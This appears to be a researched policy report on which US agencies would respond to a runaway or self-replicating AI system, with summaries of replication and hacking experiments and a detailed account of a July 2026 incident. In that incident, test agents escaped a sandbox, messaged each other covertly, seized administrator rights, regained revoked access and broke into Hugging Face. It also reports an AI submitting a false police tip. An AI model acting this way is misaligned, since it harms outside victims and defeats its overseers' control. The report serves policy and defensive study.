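# Which US agencies would respond to a runaway or self-replicating AI system

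## What a runaway AI system is and which agencies might act

A runaway AI system is one operating outside the control of its developer or operator, whether or not it copies itself to other computers. No single US agency has the job of stopping one, but several have part of that job because they already investigate computer crime, help the victims of intrusions or work against foreign networks. Which agencies would act depends mostly on where the system is running and whose machines it has reached. The companies that own those machines have much of the practical power to switch the system off.

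Most of the concern is about AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that they can carry out a series of actions by themselves. A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. Other models, such as Google's small Gemma models and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, are open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights for free, alter them and run the model.

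Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. An agent that deletes the wrong files but halts when its operator presses a key falls outside this definition. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for more serious cases, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The report found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, the people who first notice something odd have to judge for themselves whether it is a software fault, an ordinary hack or a runaway system.

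An AI system self-replicates when it sets up working copies of itself on other computers without a person's help. Each copy needs the model's weights, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) and the prompt that tells it what to do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capability to self-replicate from the propensity, meaning whether a system would try. Most of the test evidence concerns capability.

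### The agencies

Five federal bodies matter most. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigates computer intrusions as crimes and as threats to national security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, defend their networks and recover from attacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), in the Defense Department, gathers foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. US Cyber Command, a military command, defends the armed forces' networks and carries out operations against adversaries in cyberspace. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology,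 tests AI models and works on standards for them.

### Four situations

Suppose first that the system is still inside its developer's network, where an agent under test has got around a restriction and is doing things nobody asked for. The developer runs the machines, holds the logs and can shut the model down. The largest models are easier for their developers to monitor and stop because they have to run in data centers (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). There may be no outside victim to complain, so federal agencies may not know about the incident unless the company tells them.

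If an agent breaks into other people's machines, the FBI would investigate and CISA would offer the victim technical help. To the victim, the agent may look like any other intruder. Common Dreams reported that an OpenAI model broke into two outside companies in July 2026, and that Anthropic disclosed days later that three of its own models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations during internal testing. An agent can do this while its weights stay on its developer's servers, by sending commands over the network. The developer can therefore stop it at the source, but the victim still has to find and undo whatever it did.

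A developer can't shut down copies of its AI system that are running on rented cloud servers. The cloud company can, if it knows which customers' machines to check. Several companies in different countries may have to do this. Air and colleagues ran one of their experiments on machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, rented from three providers. The FBI can take a court order to an American provider. For servers abroad, it would need help from foreign police, and if they could not or would not help, the matter might pass to NSA and Cyber Command.

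If a runaway model has open weights, there may be no developer in control of it. The model needs no account that someone could close, and anyone can download the weights again after a cleanup. The affected machines could belong to businesses or households that don't know what is running on them. An agency would have to find those owners and warn them or get legal authority to act on their machines, one group of devices at a time.

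A single incident could pass through all of these stages. Responders might also misjudge which stage it has reached and, for instance, ask a developer to shut off a model that is already running elsewhere.

### The comparison with a computer worm

The closest thing the agencies have dealt with is the computer worm. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) defines a worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. WannaCry, the best-known recent example, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A self-replicating AI system would spread in the same general way, using each captured machine to reach the next, and responders would have to disable every copy.

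Unlike WannaCry, a runaway AI system can adapt. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out that every earlier worm carried a fixed set of attacks chosen by its author, so patching those flaws was enough to interrupt it. A worm with a language model inside can examine each machine it meets, write an attack to suit, and try another if that fails, so patching one flaw blocks only one of its routes. The copies can also differ from each other. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, agents moved the weights by several methods and gave each new copy different file paths and startup scripts, which makes the copies harder to find by searching for a fixed pattern.

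Large AI models need heavy hardware, which helps defenders. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied has 122 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-center graphics processors (GPUs). Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At the same ratio, one of those would fill roughly 5,000 gigabytes, and few computers outside a data center could run it. Moving and running such files leaves traces such as large transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning. These traces can be hard to spot at companies working with AI, which move big files and run GPUs all day. Replication is also much faster than typical detection. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organization needs 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry figure that Air and colleagues cite.

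A runaway AI system may also have no person behind it, whereas WannaCry had an author whom investigators could look for. Air and colleagues treat a person deliberately releasing a self-replicating agent and an agent starting to copy itself on its own as separate threats, and there is less evidence for the second. They cite the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to late 2025, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% in two years. Researchers have induced models to try, for example by telling them that they were about to be replaced. This evidence suggests that a self-replicating system is more likely to start with a person releasing it than with a model acting on its own. The same does not apply to intrusions, since the July 2026 cases began in the companies' own testing.

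### Tests of self-replication

Tests in 2025 covered parts of self-replication, but nobody had yet asked a model to perform the whole sequence. According to Air and colleagues, Pan and colleagues got a 32-billion-parameter open model to replicate in 70% of attempts, but they gave it direct access to the target computer. RepliBench, a set of tests from the same year, split replication into separate skills, such as obtaining computing power and getting model weights out of a developer's systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks.

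Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, did so in May 2026. They put an agent on one machine and a deliberately flawed web application on another, and told the agent to break in and install a working copy of a model. To succeed, the agent had to find the flaw, steal a login, gain full control of the machine, transfer the weights, start the model and get it to answer. The rates below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

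| Model | What it copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen weights | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen weights | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen weights | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen weights | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen weights | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen weights | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | its own weights | 9 of 47 (19%) |
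| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | its own weights | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4, and companies have released stronger models since. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open model, Qwen, instead (middle column). To copy itself, a private model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems, which this experiment did not test. Some models often refused the task. The larger Qwen declined 77 of its 124 runs, although describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation could get around refusals.

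The researchers then let the copies make further copies, starting with one prompt to the smaller Qwen model on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. Each server had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, before the researchers stopped it. The test was made easy in some respects, because each target had a single simple flaw, no defensive software and the right kind of GPU, and the agent had the target's address. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild.

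Guan and colleagues came closer to that problem in June. They built a worm around an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU and released it inside an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, each with a common security weakness. In 15 seven-day runs, it installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines per run and reached as many as seven generations of copies. It used published advisories to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. Machines without a GPU could still carry the worm, because they sent their model queries to captured machines that had one. Defenders might therefore be able to disable many copies by finding the few machines that run the model. The researchers had planted the weaknesses and did not design the worm to hide.

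Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, asked in October whether a replicator could run without data-center hardware. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that rate, a 400-token answer takes about 17 minutes. In a separate test on eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but failed to combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They also estimated that a replicator made from small models would double its numbers only every few days, but would have no central point to shut off.

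Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' software had launched the models, that the prompts included instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in remarks that Nolan quotes. Zhou and Freeman agree with much of this. Saxton notes that they call the results an upper bound, because the devices were open, and say that a full rogue replicator does not yet exist. Their forecast depends on small models continuing to improve at the past rate and on real devices being as badly secured as the simulated ones.

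### Tests of breaking into defended networks

The replication experiments used easy targets. AISI has also tested whether models can break into networks that somebody has tried to secure. It runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

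Eight months later the institute reported on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as imitating a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for corporate, management and research use, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The models began on a computer with network access but no login, and were told only to obtain the scrambled password of the research system's administrator.

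EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

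AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and no person or AI was watching the network and responding. Zorz also reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which makes the result weaker evidence about a properly hardened network. But real company networks also contain such mistakes, and an intruder that finds them unaided in under a day is a serious problem for responders.

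The security company Irregular found clearer limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Zero Energy ended with a stolen administrator password. The models did not have to copy themselves, so the test does not show whether a model this capable could also move its own weights out of a data center and find somewhere to run them.

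## How the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in was handled

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found the agents and removed them without knowing whose they were. A week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. By then the FBI had heard about the attack, but there is little public sign that any other federal agency took part in the response.

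Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, the company responsible for the agents, which published a technical report on August 26. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which leaves out the earlier warnings and OpenAI's response.

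### The warnings before the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that its public products use to block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. To install software, agents had to use an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI's own runs had never produced a solution to 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were among these 198.

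The agents could discuss tasks because they had found a way to leave each other notes on the Artifactory server. The practice began in May, during earlier training runs. On May 26, some agents also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time. On June 26, agents gave themselves administrator rights over the server.

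A monitoring tool raised a security alert on June 27, after agents scanned OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff let the run continue.

Late on July 4 the server failed under the volume of agent activity. Responders investigated on July 5 and found an unauthorized administrator account and small programs that let the agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6 they brought up a rebuilt server and reported the flaw to JFrog, and the cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand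 its importance, although the on-call responders had identified it on June 27.

### The break-in

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, using a different, previously unknown flaw. Over the next two days they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and relayed their traffic through it. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. On July 10 they found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens that users had left exposed in a public dataset.

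The intrusion began on Saturday, July 11. At 04:38 UTC, the agents used a dataset they had built for the purpose to make a Hugging Face server reveal some of its keys. At 16:07, they ran their first command on one of the company's machines. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. By July 13, they had joined the company's private network, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts and messaging platform.

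Altogether, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes, called workers, that handle datasets for Hugging Face. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Most of the agents' activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public but was running here with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's report gives no total for the agents, but there were many, and those in separate test runs reused and extended each other's discoveries. OpenAI had started them itself for its tests, so this was not self-replication.

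### Detection and containment

Hugging Face spotted the intrusion with a system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but still didn't know which model had powered the attack. Much of the attack had taken place over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

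OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when its monitoring tool detected unusual activity from agents breaking into more of its internal systems. The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the alert. If the agents had become inactive after July 13, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out.

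Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and had taken control of a machine underneath the Artifactory server. Some of these agents, which ran on another unreleased model, had regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left on the server. Responders would therefore have had to remove what the earlier agents left behind as well as stop them.

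In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face recognized two of these credentials as ones it had already replaced, and its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its models' role on July 21.

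Shutting the models down took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had stopped all work with the family of research models, but on July 29 they found and shut down another version. The delays below come from the dates and times in OpenAI's report.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Security alert about the agents (June 27) | First command on a Hugging Face machine (July 11) | 14 days |
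| Agents reach the internet again (July 8) | OpenAI's alert (July 19) | 11 days 12 hours |
| Hugging Face server first reveals keys (July 11) | OpenAI's alert (July 19) | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert (July 19) | Responders begin stopping the tests (July 19) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's public notice (July 16) | OpenAI links its agents to the attack (July 20) | 4 days |
| Hugging Face server first reveals keys (July 11) | OpenAI tells Hugging Face (July 20) | 9 days |
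| OpenAI's alert (July 19) | Shutdown of the last version found (July 29) | 10 days |

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But on June 27, staff received an alert and let the test continue, a failure that faster detection alone would not have fixed. Under a new rule that addresses this more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It is also building a tool that can stop every test of a given type across the company.

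The nine days before OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement matter most for the federal agencies. An agency that wanted the agents switched off would not have known to call OpenAI, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had yet identified where the attack came from.

### How commercial safeguards hampered the defenders

Hugging Face had to reconstruct what the agents had done before it could be sure what to repair. It used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, work that usually takes days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they included large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's questions about an attack from an attacker's requests for help, since the two contain much of the same material.

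The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out that a Chinese model had helped defend an American company from an attack by an American model.

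Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. It said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, through which OpenAI is helping the company's security staff use its models for defense. Federal investigators who rely on commercial models could run into the same refusals unless they have arranged special access in advance or have an open-weight model ready.

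### What the federal government did

The FBI is the only federal agency that press accounts say was told about the attack before OpenAI knew of it. On July 16 Hugging Face said it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies", without naming them. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who said the FBI already knew when OpenAI noticed the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which summarizes the Reuters reporting, adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The FBI therefore knew before July 19, and probably by July 16, though neither company has published the date it was told.

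The public record does not show what the FBI did next. The bureau declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, and Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Neither account establishes whether the FBI began an investigation, helped Hugging Face look for the attacker, or considered the agents' actions a crime. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said publicly that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

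*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by July 23. According to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Representative Lieu, an official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure. By then Hugging Face had removed the agents and OpenAI had blocked the test that produced them. The official did not describe any instruction to OpenAI or coordinated federal response.

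There is even less information about CISA and CAISI. OpenAI's technical report names no government agency that it notified, and Hugging Face's July 16 notice mentions neither body. CISA and CAISI may have helped in private. By contrast, on July 24, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice for businesses and government bodies about the incident and the risks from AI agents.

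Two new federal programs were relevant to parts of the problem. The administration launched one of them, Gold Eagle, on July 14, the day after the intrusion ended. It is a clearinghouse that checks reports of software flaws and speeds up repairs. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes it as led by the Treasury, with CISA, NSA and private companies taking part. Gold Eagle might handle flaws like the ones in Artifactory, but OpenAI mentions reporting those only to JFrog. The program's job is to get flaws fixed, not to find and stop an agent that is using them.

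The White House had also been making its review of new AI models more formal. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, writes that the White House encouraged companies to share certain proprietary models with the government close to their public release. This review would probably have missed the research model behind most of the hacking, since OpenAI never meant to release it. At the time, though, OpenAI was seeking federal approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

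After the break-in, the chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles, and its ranking member, Delia Ramirez, requested a briefing in a July 31 letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened, and they raised the problem of safeguards that get in defenders' way. Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs in a separate letter on August 10, though such letters don't oblige a company to hand anything over. OpenAI replied on August 31 by pointing to material it had already published. Casar's office called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs.

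Others wanted new policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter to President Trump on July 30 calling the incident a warning shot. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's first announcement named only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later, on July 28, it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the same day that agents had broken into a customer's application. The customer had left the application accessible without a login, and Modal's own platform remained secure. On July 30, Anthropic reported three compromised organizations. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the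 model in those cases had reached the internet from an Anthropic partner's test environment. A developer may have to work through a partner to investigate and stop models it tests on that partner's systems.

In early September it emerged that OpenAI agents had also been using an abandoned German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had known for weeks but confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. A September 9 letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites researchers who found that the agents may have tried to impersonate the site's administrators. The agents had also shared ways around their restrictions and used anonymity tools to hide their activity. That same day, Satter and Seetharaman reported that agents had used more than 10 other websites for unauthorized communication,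 which OpenAI had not disclosed. They wrote that this behavior fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam, but website owners still had to deal with agents whose developer had not warned them.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had collected public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and from the Census Bureau, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, seen private information or changed anything. Most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research on public pages.

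Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a simple hack of a website belonging to the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said its reviews had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found rogue activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. An agency trying to respond would have the same difficulty, and it can't ask a developer to stop an agent until it knows whose agent it is.

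Anthropic made a similar disclosure on October 9, 2026, reporting in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

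In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack several times faster, perhaps because thousands of hacking actions set off more alarms than a single false message. A more convincing false tip could have wasted detectives' time during those two months.

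### The parts of a response that remain untested

In the Hugging Face case, the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, as far as its report shows. The agents installed small scripts on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds, but these were for remote control and could not have run the models by themselves. No published account of the later cases describes a working copy of a model that survived after its developer acted.

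Nobody had to get a court order to clean other people's computers, ask a cloud provider to search its customers' machines, or decide whether the military should act abroad. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both American companies, and they shared evidence willingly once they had made contact. If the operator had been hostile or unknown, investigators would have had to identify the source without that help.

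Developers did have to find and shut down their own agents, and even that was slow. OpenAI took ten days after its alert to find every version of the research model that it has reported shutting down, even though the models were running in its own research environment. Finding copies on other people's computers would probably take longer.

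## How a report reaches federal responders

Federal agencies will usually learn about a runaway AI system only if a company decides to tell them. The FBI, for example, heard about the July 2026 break-in because Hugging Face chose to report it. No federal law in force in December 2026 appears to require an AI developer to report a runaway system. California requires developers to report the most serious incidents to a state office, which can decide whether to forward the reports to the federal government. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. A federal rule on reporting cyberattacks had not cleared White House review as of November.

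### Who would notice first

A developer is best placed to tell what its own agents are doing because it holds their logs and knows what it told them to do, but its staff may still misread the evidence. OpenAI's responders had an alert about the agents two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

A victim that sees an intruder on its machines has an obvious reason to call for help. Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did and recognized it as the work of an autonomous AI system, but could not tell whose system it was. A cloud company might notice large file transfers or heavy GPU use on a customer's machines, though ordinary AI work looks much the same. An intelligence agency such as NSA might be the first to notice copies on foreign servers, where American companies have no logs. In that case, the report would start inside the federal government, and the reporting laws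 would hardly matter.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests making detection easier with a common format for security alerts about AI agents and lasting identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. An identifier would help with the problem Hugging Face had if the agent kept it, but an agent that steals logins and relays its traffic through other people's machines might not keep it.

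### Warning signs

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which proposes seven signs that people are losing control of an AI system. The paper borrows its method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a coming threat in advance and then watch for them. The last column of the table below compares the seven signs with what is publicly known about the July agents.

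| Warning sign | What the AI system does | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to behave | Unclear |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or coordinates with other AI systems to get around human control | Yes: agents traded discoveries through notes on a server |
| Deception | Gives people false beliefs by misstating or omitting facts | Unclear |
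| Self-preserving behavior | Acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement | Possibly: later agents regained access that staff had revoked |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Takes permissions, logins or data it was not given | Yes: agents made themselves administrators and used stolen credentials |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues an aim its developer did not intend | Possibly: agents hunted for answers instead of solving the tasks |
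| Model and behavior drift | Gradually becomes less aligned during use | No public evidence |

Both of the clear signs had appeared by June 27, two weeks before the break-in.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also proposed warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents with AI systems in ordinary use, and Level 3 includes a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and attempts to correct the system don't work.

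The July case is hard to place on this scale. The agents were running in a test, which suggests Level 1, but they harmed an outside company and showed at least two of the signs, which is closer to Level 4. The levels have no legal force, so reaching Level 4 does not by itself require a developer to call anyone. Officials who received a call might not know how to interpret it. The institute ran two tabletop exercises on loss of control and found that policymakers generally knew little about what it is or what it could lead to.

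### What the state laws count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in almost identical words. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, any of these qualifies:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
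- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" on its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

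The definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by a runaway AI system. An agent could escape its developer, copy itself to a thousand computers and cost their owners $500 million without meeting the first three conditions, as long as nobody was hurt. The developer would then have to report it only if the deception condition applied. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is much broader. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system operating beyond its intended scope or subverting shutdown mechanisms, with no minimum number of deaths.

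Only developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, must report incidents. The small open-weight models that researchers have used in replication experiments probably fall well below that threshold. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it. None of the three laws requires cloud companies or victims to report.

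### The state reporting routes

Only California's law, SB 53, is in force. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short description, and it must say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The office must review each developer's report. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office doesn't have to review them. A victim such as Hugging Face could file one, though it would struggle to explain why an incident qualifies without knowing which model was involved.

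If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an "appropriate" authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This is the only part of the state laws that could send a report directly to a federal responder, since the developer could choose to tell the FBI. But it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

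Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it can't wait to report until it has finished investigating. A 24-hour rule applies when lives are in imminent danger.

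Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, but developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, five days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

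California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. New York and Illinois can impose fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Route | In force in December 2026? | Who reports | Usual deadline | First recipient | Do federal agencies get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developer | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | If the state chooses |
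| New York RAISE Act | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Frontier developer | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | If the state chooses |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Frontier developer | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | If the state chooses |
| Federal critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | No, final rule pending in November | Covered infrastructure organization | 72 hours | CISA | Yes |
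| Voluntary report | Yes | Anyone | None | FBI or CISA | Yes |

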